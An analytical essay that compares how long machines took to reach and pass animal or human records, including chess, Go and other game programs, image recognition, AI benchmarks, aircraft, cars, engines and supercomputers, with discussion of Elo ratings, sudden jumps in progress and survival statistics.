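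Engineers make modern AI software by training it, which means adjusting a program over a huge number of examples. Training takes far more computing than using the result. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that labels photographs. It takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one image, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much. A computer that only just matched the brain's speed would be poorly suited to training, because even if it learned as efficiently as a person, it would need 20 years to get the experience of a 20-year-old. LineShine could do the same number of operations in a little over three days under the middle estimate of the brain's speed, or in about 11 months under the high one.

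Memory can also limit a machine before speed does. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network whose synapse strengths would have taken about 10,000 terabytes to store. He didn't have that much memory, so his program recalculated the network's wiring at every step.

But a machine can beat people at a narrow enough task with much less computing power than a brain. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, its general-purpose processors scored about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second on Linpack, a thousandth of the low estimate for the brain, though it also used specialised chess chips.

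## How long did game-playing and recognition programs take to pass the best humans?

Chess and Go programs each needed 49 years to match the best human players, counting from the first program that played the game, and draughts programs needed 43. Programs that label photographs took at least 14 years to reach the level of an untrained volunteer and three more to match a trained one. Since 2023, programs have passed the human score on some new tests within a year of the test's publication. That score is usually an average, which is far easier to beat than a world champion.

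Games, unlike flying and lifting, let us measure how long machines spend inside the human range. The five case studies by AI Impacts split each history into the years before programs reached beginner level, the years from there to the best human, and the years since. The table also includes limit poker, a form of the game with fixed bet sizes, from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which follows their template.

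| Task | First program | Human beginner level | Best human matched | Beginner to best human | Time to parity | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1957 | 2006 (or 1997) | 49 years (or 40) | 49 years (or 40) | No known source for the 1957 rating |
| Draughts | 1951 | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years | 43 years | The champion withdrew ill |
| Go | 1968 | by 1987 | 2017 | at least 30 years | 49 years | The 1987 date is an informed guess |
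| Limit poker | by 1983 | by 1997 (above average) | 2015 | 18 years | at least 32 years | Few games against ordinary players |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 1998 | not shown | more than 20 years | more than 20 years | The program beat a strong professional, not the best |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | by 1998 | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years | at least 17 years | The "best human" is one trained volunteer |

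### Chess

According to AI Impacts, Alan Turing published a program in 1951 that could play a full game of chess, but he had to work out its moves on paper. Alex Bernstein's 1957 program was the first complete one to run on a computer. AI Impacts rates it at about 800 Elo, the level of a human beginner, based on a graph in a 1999 book by Hans Moravec, who gave no source. Another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1,000 in about 1950, when no computer could play a full game. If Bernstein's program was weaker than a beginner, programs entered the human range after 1957 and crossed it in less than 49 years, but the time to parity with the best humans would stay the same.

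The evidence improves after programs began entering human tournaments. *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* dates the first programs rated above 2,200, the informal threshold for a master, to the early 1980s. In 1988 Hitech, built by Hans Berliner's team at Carnegie Mellon University, became the first to pass 2,400. Deep Thought, built by a rival team at the same university, then beat a grandmaster and earned a rating of 2,552.

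In 1990, experts still disagreed about how close machines were to the champion. Berliner's team wrote that searching more moves ahead, without adding chess knowledge, would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu's team, which had built Deep Thought, projected that deeper search would lead to a rating of 3,400. The team's next machine, Deep Blue, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, though it was probably several hundred points short of 3,400.

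Another AI Impacts page dates superhuman chess to 1997 instead of 2006, because Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ that year. But Deep Blue had lost to him 4 to 2 the year before, so it scored 5½ out of 12 over both matches, although IBM upgraded it in between.

Regan also estimated how well each side played by comparing its moves with the choices of a strong chess program, using a model fitted to thousands of games between people with known ratings. By this method, Deep Blue played at a rating of 2,850 in 1997, give or take 190, and Kasparov at 2,585, give or take 260. The ranges overlap, and Kasparov was far below his usual strength.

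Later results favour the later date, because champions could still draw matches against programs several years after Deep Blue. In 2002 and 2003 Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken his title, drew all three of their matches against programs. In 2005 the machine Hydra scored 5½ out of 6 against Michael Adams, one of the world's strongest grandmasters, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik by 4 to 2. That year Rybka's rating of 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list passed Kasparov's peak by only 51 points.

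### What a rating lead means

The gap between two Elo ratings determines the expected score, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half:

weaker player's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating gap ÷ 400))

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 51 (Rybka and Kasparov's peak, 2006) | 43% |
| 191 | 25% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 676 (best program and Carlsen's peak, 2020) | 2% |

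In July 2020 the best program on the Swedish list had a rating of 3,558, and the human record was Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Under the Elo formula, that 676-point gap gives Carlsen an expected score of about 2 per cent. Over 100 games he might draw four and lose 96.

To be clearly superior, meaning that it wins most games, a program needs a larger lead than Rybka's. With a lead of 191 points, a program scores 75 per cent, for example by winning half its games and drawing the rest. The top program's rating rose by 656 points between 2006 and 2020, or 47 a year. At a steady pace, it would have been 191 points above the human record in about 2009 and 400 points above it, the threshold for "far beyond", in about 2014. By 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, was rated just below 3,500.

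Before 2006 the pace was almost the same. The rise from 800 points in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006 averages 43 points a year, or between 35 and 51 if the 1957 figure is off by up to 400 points. Passing the best human made little visible difference to how fast chess programs improved. AI Impacts also found no jump worth ten years of progress on the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years and came when the testers added a much stronger version of Rybka and faster computers at the same time.

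The gap between human and computer ratings is less certain than the formula suggests, because the two groups rarely play each other. The chess website Lichess tells its users that ratings compare players only within the same pool. Regan counts at most a few hundred notable games between people and computers under standard tournament conditions in 40 years, and games between programs don't link the two scales. The Swedish testers adjusted their list several times to match human results. In the forum thread *Real engine ELO*, the programmer Stefan Pohl recalls that they lowered it by 100 points twice in about 20 years, because computer ratings tend to drift upwards.

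A chess program's rating depends heavily on the pool in which it is measured. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3,612 for standard chess on a single processor. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives the same program 3,829 in a variant that shuffles some of the starting pieces and 4,093 in Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the whole back row. Only the standard chess rating is even roughly comparable with Carlsen's 2,882. The gap of 730 points implies an expected score for Carlsen of about 1.5 per cent.

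*A direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* includes one contributor's rule of thumb for converting a program's rating to the human scale, which is to multiply it by 0.7 and add 840. The rule is for a different rating list, but applied to the 2020 figure of 3,558 it gives about 3,331. Carlsen would then be 449 points behind and score about 7 per cent. Programs would still count as far beyond the best human, but only just.

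The Swedish list has lately risen more slowly. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) puts Lc0 first with 3,610 points, 52 above the leader of July 2020, a rise of about 18 points a year. Regan gives a reason to expect a ceiling. If a strong program can draw a tenth of its games against a perfect opponent, it scores at least 5 per cent, and by the rating formula the perfect player can be rated at most 511 points higher. That limit is lower if the program can draw more often.

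### Draughts, Go, poker and StarCraft

Christopher Strachey's draughts program first ran in England in July 1951. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates beginner level to about 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM showed his program on television. It bases this date partly on the demonstration reportedly raising IBM's share price. Better evidence is a comment in the study's notes by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later built the champion program Chinook, that Samuel's program could easily beat novices. In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM called one of the country's foremost players, though he had never won even his state championship.

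Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994 before pancreatic cancer forced him to withdraw. It never won a match against him, so 1994 is at best the year it drew level with him. Tinsley was far stronger than any other human, so a program that could draw with him was probably already better than everyone else. In 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, so no program can be much better than a human who plays almost perfectly.

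The first Go program dates from 1968. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) estimates that programs reached beginner level no later than 1987. Early programs seldom played in tournaments, so she relied on guesses from the programmer David Fotland and a Go wiki. She also had to decide when programs passed the best human. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, but they played only three games. That October, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, a lead of about 363 Elo points. The new version would therefore be at least Ke Jie's equal if the May version could win 11 per cent of its games against him, and the May version had won all three.

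The pace in Go was far less even than in chess. In 1997 the best program beat an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start, according to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional without a head start. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by 4 games to 1. Someone who looked only at the progress from professional to champion level would conclude that machines cross the top of the human range in months.

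The poker program ORAC reportedly beat professionals in private tests in 1983 but mostly lost to champions the next year. The University of Alberta's Loki was better than an average player by 1997, and in 2015 the university's Cepheus played limit poker so well that its makers called it unbeatable. The 18 years between Loki and Cepheus may overstate how long programs took to pass the best humans, because the university's Polaris, first built in 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals. Programs also beat professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017 and at the six-player game in 2019.

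The StarCraft study is the weakest of the five. Korzekwa (2020) lists 2018 as the year programs became superhuman, but his text describes them only as having reached a "broadly high professional level". DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten MaNa, a professional who placed about 13th in that year's championship circuit. A later version ranked above 99.8 per cent of players, which is still short of the best. The starting date is also uncertain, because Korzekwa bases his impression that a simple program could beat a novice in 1998 on private conversations with programmers. The 1998 game was also the original StarCraft, whereas AlphaStar played StarCraft II. His table gives the interval as about 21 years, although 1998 to 2018 is 20.

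### Labelling photographs

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. In its yearly contest, which began in 2010, a program guessed up to five of 1,000 categories for each picture and was right if one of them matched the label. The best program was wrong 28.2 per cent of the time in 2010. In 2012, AlexNet won by a wide margin with an error rate of 15.3 per cent.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) had to collect its own data on beginners. Five people from the group and its circle of friends tried the task without a time limit, and their error rates ranged from 11 to 26 per cent, with a median of 19. AlexNet beat the median of the five but not the best of them. For the best human, AI Impacts used a different volunteer, who had learned many of the categories by practising on a few hundred pictures and then got 5.1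 per cent of 1,500 wrong. In a sample of that size, chance alone could shift the error rate by about a percentage point either way.

A Microsoft program reached an error rate of 4.9 per cent on ImageNet in February 2015, too close to the human rate to show which was better, and another reached 3.6 per cent that December, which is clearly better than humans. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives 2017 as the year programs reached half the human error rate, a fair equivalent of clear superiority. Further gains on this test would mean little, because about 6 per cent of ImageNet's labels are wrong, and beyond a certain point a program can improve its score only by learning to repeat the mistakes.

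A higher score on a collection of test pictures does not mean that a program recognizes images better than people do. People still outperformed high-scoring programs in real use, according to AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024), partly because nobody had measured how hard the test pictures were. A collection with too many easy pictures makes a program look closer to human ability than it is.

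### Is the human range narrow or wide?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, drew a well-known picture of intelligence as a line on which a mouse and a chimpanzee are far apart but the "village idiot" and Einstein are very close together. He reasoned that all human brains have nearly the same design, while evolution took an immense time to get from mouse to human. People who accept this picture often infer that if an AI took decades to reach the level of a dull human, it would need hardly any more time to pass a genius.

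The chess record seems to directly contradict Yudkowsky's argument. By AI Impacts' dates, chess programs spent no time below the human range and 49 years inside it. Draughts programs spent about 88 per cent of the time they took to match the best humans inside the range, and Go programs at least 61 per cent, but ImageNet programs spent at most 18 per cent. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, had found Yudkowsky's argument persuasive until he saw Grace's data, and he proposed several ways to reconcile the two.

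Grace's own explanation is that people differ mainly because they carry different harmful mutations. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but that does not mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the narrow-range argument outright. In this view, the similarity of human brains is little evidence of how much engineering separates a poor thinker from a good one. The range could be wide or narrow in engineering terms, so AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that human variation alone is almost no evidence about the pace of AI.

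Alexander worried that this still didn't explain the much larger gap between a mouse and an ordinary person. He suggested that chess is a poor way to measure that gap because brains did not evolve to play chess. He compared the brain to a powerful gaming computer whose owner can only use it to play Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. The calculator would be very slow, however fast the computer was. A bad chess player may likewise be using only a small part of the brain's capacity, so a simple program can match a beginner immediately.

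This predicts a wide human range in chess and a narrow one in tasks that brains evolved for, such as seeing. ImageNet fits, since programs spent at least 14 years below the human range and three inside it. Alexander's counterexample was driving, which also depends on sight and movement. In 2017 he had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. He also considered that programs might be much better than people at some parts of a task and much worse at others, so that their average falls inside the human range. That possibility weakens the picture, which depends on ranking all minds on one scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses this assumption.

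His last suggestion was that the human range is enormous, with Einstein as far above an average person as that person is above a mouse. An AI improving steadily would then take years to cross the range, which would give people more time to prepare. But such a range would also mean that evolution had raised intelligence a long way in a short time, so raising it further might be easy.

It also matters where in the range an AI starts to be useful. *Discussion how broad is the human cognitive spectrum* argues that the median practitioner of many mental tasks is much closer to a beginner than to the best. In chess, for example, a beginner is rated 800, an average player 1,500 and the record is 2,882, so the average player is only a third of the way up. A program gaining 43 points a year needs 16 years to go from beginner to average and another 32 to reach the record.

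In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated the distance between his village idiot and Einstein, but he estimated that AI had crossed it in less than 7 per cent of the field's 75 years, or about five years. Whether that supports his picture depends on the measure, because five years is a small share of the field's history but much longer than the days or weeks that some readers had taken the picture to imply. AI Impacts acknowledges that the evidence against a narrow range comes mostly from board games.

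### Are recent crossings faster?

Since the ImageNet contest, researchers have mostly compared AI with people on fixed tests with a measured human score. The table shows the time from the month a test appeared to the month a program first passed that score.

| Test | Published | Human score | Program passed it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest | 2010 | 94.9% (one trained volunteer) | 2015 | 5 years |
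| SQuAD, questions about Wikipedia passages | June 2016 | 82.3% (paid online workers) | January 2018 | 19 months |
| SuperGLUE, language puzzles | May 2019 | 89.8% (paid online workers) | January 2021 | 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-1, visual puzzles | November 2019 | about 64% (average person) | December 2024 | 61 months |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | November 2023 | about 70% (experts in the field) | September 2024 | 10 months |
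| ARC-AGI-2, harder visual puzzles | March 2025 | 60% (average person) | by February 2026 | 11 months at most |

One of the fastest rises in AI scores was on ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The best AI score rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 84.6 per cent in February 2026, well above the average person's score.

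Programs passed the last two tests in the table in about half the time they took to pass SQuAD and SuperGLUE. Six tests are too few to establish a trend, and ARC-AGI-1 took five years to pass, longer than any of the others. But a plausible reason for the speed-up is that the language models that passed GPQA had already learned from an enormous amount of text and could attempt a new test as soon as it appeared, whereas chess and Go programmers had to build a new program for each game.

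These intervals aren't comparable with the 49 years for chess, because they start at a much later stage of development. ImageNet programs passed the trained volunteer five years after the contest began, but at least 17 years after the first programs that could classify images. Test designers also tend to choose questions that current AI gets wrong, so a program's first score is low even if it is already good at similar questions. The interval then depends partly on how well the designers guessed what would be hard for AI.

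The human score is also usually lower than what the best humans could get. ARC-AGI-2 includes only puzzles that at least two people had solved, so a group can get them all right even though the average person gets 60 per cent. Passing the average is more like beating a 1,500-rated chess player than beating Carlsen. By that standard chess took about 16 years rather than 49, assuming programs improved at an even pace from 1957. The people who took these tests had also practised very little, while a chess champion has trained since childhood.

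A test also has a fixed list of questions and a maximum score. Chess programs' ratings kept rising for at least 17 years after they passed the best human, but a program that scores 100 per cent on a test cannot score higher, so the test cannot measure how far beyond humans it is. Questions may leak into the text a model learns from, which raises its score without making it more capable. A human opponent can adapt. Alexander notes that long after Deep Blue's victory, strong players could still steer games into the kinds of position that computers handled badly.

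## What do the intervals show when set side by side?

Machines have taken between zero and about 250 years to match the best animal or human. Reaching ten times that level has taken as little as 3 more years, though trains still have not done so after 178. The two intervals are largely unrelated. Cars took 130 years to match the cheetah and another 98 to reach ten times its speed, while supercomputers took 63 years to match the middle estimate of the brain's speed and only 3 more to reach ten times that.

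The table gives each interval in years, as of October 2026. For chess and Go, the last two columns give the time to clear superiority and to a 400-point Elo lead. For photographs, "twice" means half the human error rate.

| Machine and rival | Time to parity | Parity to twice the record | Parity to ten times the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines, draught horse (power) | 0 | 0 | at most 62 |
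| Aeroplanes, swift (level speed) | 7 | 9 | 41 |
| Aeroplanes, peregrine (diving speed) | at most 17 | 11 | 45 |
| Aeroplanes, vulture (altitude) | 24 | 31 | at least 99 |
| Aeroplanes, godwit (distance) | 43 | 40 | at least 80 |
| Draughts programs, best human | 43 | – | – |
| Trains, cheetah (speed) | 44 | 55 | at least 178 |
| Chess programs, best human | 49 (or 40) | about 3 | about 8 |
| Go programs, best human | 49 | less than 1 | not measured |
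| Two-legged robots, best human (100 metres) | 53 | not yet | not yet |
| Steam engines, blue whale (power) | about 62 | at most 58 | at most 71 |
| Supercomputers, brain (middle estimate) | 63 | 2 | 3 |
| Cars, cheetah (speed) | 130 (13 from Benz) | 11 | 98 |
| Engines, muscle (efficiency) | 185 | about 90 | impossible |
| Engines, muscle (power per kilogram) | at most 191 | 0 | 28 |
| Calculating machines, clerk (arithmetic) | at most about 250 | 0 | 10 to 49 |
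| Programs, trained volunteer (photographs) | at least 17 | 2 | – |
| StarCraft programs, best human | more than 20 | – | – |
| Limit poker programs, best human | at least 32 | – | – |
| Legged robots, cheetah (100 metres) | at least 60 | – | – |
| Aeroplanes, swift (time aloft) | at least 122 | – | – |

Poker and photograph-labelling programs have matched the best humans, but nobody knows exactly when the first program of either kind ran, so their intervals are minimums too.

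The last column mixes multiples that are easy to reach with others that are hard. An aeroplane that flies ten times as fast at the same height needs about 1,000 times the power, unless designers reduce its drag. A supercomputer that is ten times as fast needs roughly ten times as many of the same chips. This difference explains part of the gap between 41 years and 3.

### Growth before and after parity

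The formula for steady doubling in the mole example can also be written with yearly growth. If performance grows by a fraction g every year, the time a machine needs to reach k times the record is:

years = ln k ÷ ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A machine that improves by 5 per cent a year takes 14 years to go from matching the record to doubling it, and 47 years to reach ten times the record. At 50 per cent a year, doubling the record takes less than 2 years and reaching ten times it takes less than 6.

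The top speed of aeroplanes rose by 11 per cent a year, from 55 kilometres per hour on the Flyer's first day to 120 in May 1911, when Nieuport passed the swift's speed. At that rate, aeroplanes would have reached ten times the swift's speed about 22 years later. They took 41 years because growth averaged 5.5 per cent a year between 1911 and 1952. Growth halved after parity, but this looks like much weaker evidence that matching the swift mattered when growth is measured over shorter periods.

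| Period | Record at start and end (km/h) | Growth per year | km/h gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1903 to May 1909 | 55 to 55 | 0% | 0 |
| May 1909 to May 1911 (parity) | 55 to 120 | 49% | 33 |
| May 1911 to September 1913 | 120 to 204 | 25% | 35 |
| September 1913 to April 1939 | 204 to 755 | 5% | 22 |
| April 1939 to August 1955 | 755 to 1,323 | 3.5% | 35 |
| August 1955 to May 1965 | 1,323 to 3,332 | 10% | 207 |
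| May 1965 to July 1976 | 3,332 to 3,530 | 0.5% | 18 |
| Since July 1976 | 3,530 | 0% | 0 |

From the two years or so before aeroplanes matched the swift to the two years or so after, their percentage growth in speed fell by half, but the gain in kilometres per hour stayed almost the same. Whether progress slowed as aeroplanes passed the swift therefore depends on which measure one uses, and neither is obviously the right one. The biggest change of pace in kilometres per hour came much later, in the 1950s.

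The same problem affects programs that label photographs. The essay *performance trends in ai* (2017) originally described progress in image recognition as slowing down, but its author later withdrew the claim, because accuracy cannot go above 100 per cent and so its gains have to shrink. In the ImageNet contest, progress slowed when measured by accuracy but sped up when measured by error rate. The best program's accuracy rose by about 6.5 percentage points a year from 2010 to 2012 and by about 4 a year from 2012 to 2015, while its error rate shrank by 26 per cent a year in the earlier period and 38 per cent in the later one.

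The next table compares average growth before and after parity across the contests that have enough data.

| Contest | Before parity | After parity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes, level speed | 11% a year | 5.5% (to 1952) | slowed |
| Aeroplanes, distance | 30% | 2% (to 1986) | slowed |
| Trains, speed | 8% | 1% (to 2015) | slowed |
| Cars, speed, from Benz | 15% | 2.5% (to 1997) | slowed |
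| Cars, speed, from Cugnot | 2.5% | 2.5% (to 1997) | held |
| Engines, efficiency | 1.9% | 0.8% (to the 1980s) | slowed |
| Engines, power per kilogram, from Daimler | about 23% | 6.5% (to 1931) | slowed |
| Engines, power per kilogram, from Long Benton | 3.7% | 6.5% (to 1931) | quickened |
| Supercomputers, middle estimate of the brain | about 90% (from 1993) | 53% (to 2026) | slowed |
| Calculating machines | about 4% | about 4%, then 41% from the 1940s | held, then quickened |
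| Chess programs | 43 Elo points a year | 47 points (to 2020) | held |

Growth slowed in most of them, but that alone doesn't show that parity had any effect. Percentage growth tends to be fastest when a machine is new and bad, so growth will usually be slower in the later years wherever one puts the dividing line. For example, we could divide the aeroplane speed record at September 1929, a date unrelated to parity with birds. Speed grew by almost 10 per cent a year before then and by 4 per cent a year from then until 1976, which is a bigger slowdown than the one at parity.

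An effect is also unlikely because, as with the godwit, engineers could hardly react to passing a record that nobody had measured. Sharp timed his cheetah 66 years after Jenatzy's run, and the Swedish team filmed its swifts 99 years after Nieuport's record. Builders of calculating machines and steam engines knew their rivals, since they sold their products as replacements for clerks and horses, but the evidence on what happened next is poor for both. Newcomen's engine was ahead of the horse from the start, and the figures for early calculating machines are too rough to show a small change.

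Chess is the only good test of whether the pace of progress changes once machines match the best humans, because programmers spent decades trying to beat the world champion and kept measuring afterward. Chess programs improved at nearly the same pace before and after 2006, which fits the claim that it doesn't change. No other contest clearly contradicts that claim.

### Plateaus

Joersz and Morgan flew an SR-71, an American spy plane, at 3,530 kilometres per hour in July 1976, and no crewed jet has officially gone faster in the 50 years since. The car speed record has stood since Thrust SSC's run in October 1997. The record for distance flown without refuelling has stood since 2006, when Steve Fossett flew 41,467 kilometres, only 3 per cent further than the Voyager aircraft had twenty years before.

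Such pauses make average growth depend on when one stops counting. The aeroplane speed record grew by 5.3 per cent a year from 1911 to 1976, but by only 3.0 per cent a year from 1911 to 2026, because it has not been broken since 1976. If it had kept growing at 5.3 per cent, it would now be about 46,000 kilometres per hour, which is faster than a spacecraft needs to go to escape the Earth's gravity.

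A plateau can also end abruptly. John Cobb's car reached 394 miles per hour in 1947, and by 1963 the record was only 3 per cent higher. Jet engines then raised it by 47 per cent in a little over two years. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, the record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before the second jet car of 1964 and by 164 a year from then through 1965. This jump came more than sixty years after cars passed the cheetah.

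The longest pause on record is in building height. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that after the Egyptians built a pyramid 146.5 metres high, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. Tall buildings are expensive, so a record stands until someone is willing to pay to break it, and few people would attribute this gap to the difficulty of piling up more stone.

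### Sudden jumps

Averages can't tell us whether a machine might leap far past its rival in a single step. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group substantially updated in 2020, looked for such steps in the history of technology. It measured each one in years of earlier progress, by a method that AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out:

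1. Work out how fast the record was improving each year before the new machine.
2. Calculate how many years that pace would have needed to produce the new gain.
3. Subtract the years that actually passed since the previous record.

For example, a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new machine scores 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and 5 years passed, so the jump is worth 95 years. Subtracting the years that passed keeps a long standstill followed by a catch-up from counting as a jump.

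AI Impacts counted jumps of ten years or more and called those of at least a hundred years "large". A researcher then judged whether the earlier trend had been regular enough for each jump to stand out clearly, and AI Impacts called the jumps that did "robust".

AI Impacts examined 38 trends. Twenty contained a jump worth at least ten years of progress, 15 contained a large jump, and 12 contained a large jump that also stood out clearly. Ten events caused these clear, large jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the Paris Gun of the First World War and the first nuclear weapons. Those weapons released about 4,500 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, whereas earlier explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half of TNT's strength to twice it. None of the ten events was related to catching up with an animal. On average, jumps of this kind accounted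 for 14 per cent of a trend's total progress, and ordinary improvement accounted for the rest.

Most of the trends that overlap with the contests here moved smoothly. Chess ratings had no jump of ten years or more, and airspeed had only the one in 1956. For land speed, AI Impacts found no such jumps when it fitted one straight line to the whole history, but four, of 12 to 25 years, when it fitted several lines. It also found no ten-year jump in image recognition when the program AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, although *Performance Trends in AI* describes that year as a break in the trend. The contest had existed for only two years by then, which was too short a time to establish a normal rate of progress.

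The choice of curve can matter far more than that. Grace describes the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes had been growing by a fixed percentage a year, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing faster and faster, and extending their curve makes the *Great Eastern* only 11 or 13 years early.

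Grace also explains how a machine can improve smoothly and still produce a jump in the record. Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship, and the first non-stop flight that year was about four times as fast as the record liner. The Wright Flyer of 1903 was as fast as the record liner of 1909, so if it could have carried enough fuel to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aeroplanes got faster every few years, but none could fly far enough to affect the transatlantic record until 1919, when sixteen years of gains in speed appeared in it at once. Newcomen's engine may have a time to parity of zero for a similar reason. An engine too weak to keep a mine dry would not have found a buyer, so the first engine anyone used for the job was already stronger than a horse.

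### Keeping the unfinished cases

Leaving out the intervals that haven't ended makes any average too short, because the longest intervals are the most likely to be unfinished. Doctors face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They don't know how long those patients will live, but they know how long each has lived so far, and survival analysis uses that information.

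Take the time from parity to ten times the record, with one metric for each machine. It took supercomputers 3 years, engines 28 (on power per kilogram), aeroplanes 41 (on level speed) and cars 98. Chess programs took about 8 years to get 400 points ahead. The average of the five is 36 years. Trains have been trying for 178 years and should count too. The simplest method assumes that an unfinished interval has the same chance of ending in any year, and estimates the average as:

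average = total years observed ÷ number of intervals that have ended

The six intervals add up to 356 years. Five have ended, and dividing the total by five gives an estimated average of 71 years, twice what it would be without the unfinished interval.

The Kaplan–Meier method doesn't assume a fixed chance per year, which is a poor description of machines that improve steadily. It goes through the intervals from shortest to longest and, each time one ends, calculates what share of those still under observation ended at that length. Measuring aeroplanes by distance instead of speed gives an interval that is still open after 80 years, which shows how the method treats an unfinished case in the middle of the list.

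| Years after parity | Intervals still under observation | What happens | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | supercomputers reach ten times the record | 83% |
| 8 | 5 | chess programs lead by 400 points | 67% |
| 28 | 4 | engines reach ten times the record | 50% |
| 80 | 3 | aeroplanes (distance) have not yet done so, and leave the count | 50% |
| 98 | 2 | cars reach ten times the record | 25% |

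By this method, a quarter of such intervals last longer than 98 years. Without trains and aeroplanes, the estimate would be that none do. Including them raises the simple average from 71 years to 99, with aeroplanes measured by distance.

With only six cases, these figures are little more than an illustration. The method also assumes that unfinished intervals resemble the finished ones and will eventually end. Trains may never reach 1,035 kilometres per hour with people aboard, because nobody may ever want them to. Engine efficiency doesn't belong in the calculation, since a tenfold lead is impossible there. Two-legged robots have been observed for only two months, so they add almost no information yet.

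### How many separate cases are there?

The 21 rows of the combined table aren't all independent evidence. Five concern aeroplanes, and the rows for the swift and the peregrine come from the same list of speed records, which is why they show similar intervals, 41 and 45 years, to ten times the record. Adding the fastest bat would give 44 years. Counting these as three separate confirmations of a pattern would be a mistake, because all three come from one curve.

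The other aeroplane rows differ more, but they still share engines, materials and two world wars. Statisticians have a formula for how much such related measurements are worth:

independent cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of measurements and r is the average correlation between any two of them, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. If the five aeroplane rows had a correlation of 0.5, which is only a guess, they would count as about 1.7 independent cases. Adding a hundred more metrics with the same correlation would still leave the total below 2.

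The engine, aeroplane and car rows are also related, because they partly record the same progress in engines. The Rolls-Royce R, which brought engines to ten times muscle's power per kilogram in 1931, powered the seaplane that broke the airspeed record that year. Malcolm Campbell put one in the car that broke the land speed record in 1933, and George Eyston put two in the car that broke it in 1937. Thrust SSC ran on two jet engines designed for aircraft.

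Computers account for another group. Half of the 16 intervals that have both an end and a usable starting date lie between 43 and 63 years, and four of those eight are draughts, chess, Go and the comparison of supercomputers with the brain. All four began between 1945 and 1968, when computers were new, and ended between 1994 and 2017, after chips had been getting faster for decades. These four may reflect how long computers took to become powerful more than how long machines in general take to match a living rival, so half a century may not be the normal time to parity.

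### Who chose the cases?

Machines have reached parity in 18 of the table's 21 rows. This does not mean a machine has an 86 per cent chance of matching biology at any given task, because the rows are not a fair sample from a defined group of tasks. Flying, racing and chess are in the table because people kept records of them, and people keep records of contests that machines have some hope of winning. AI Impacts' list of 32 tasks for comparing evolution with engineering includes the work of the liver, for which there are no competition records.

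The study of sudden jumps has the same limit. AI Impacts says it collected about ninety suggestions of trends to study, partly by offering a reward and partly by searching online for graphs with abrupt rises, and had not finished with around fifty of them. It chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and it describes its result as at most an upper bound on how common jumps are.

Such a bound can be far above the true rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 technological trends, or 2 per cent, contain a clear, large jump. Dramatic stories are easy to remember, so a researcher who asks around might hear about 10 of those 20 and about 20 of the other 980. A third of the trends on the researcher's list would then contain a jump, close to the 12 out of 38 that AI Impacts found. That result could have come from a true rate of 2 per cent or of 30 per cent.

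The choice of metric can favour either machines or animals. Alexey Guzey's satire *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs*, partly written by the language model GPT-3, argues for the birds. It concedes that planes fly fast, but points out that none has ever caught a goat and thrown it off a cliff like an eagle, or pushed rival eggs out of a nest like a cuckoo chick, and that planes flap their wings far less often than birds. The narrator concludes that machines are nowhere near "general flight", a parody of how people talk about general intelligence. The complaints about what planes can't do are roughly true, but they wouldn't have helped anyone in 1903 predict how planes would change travel or war.

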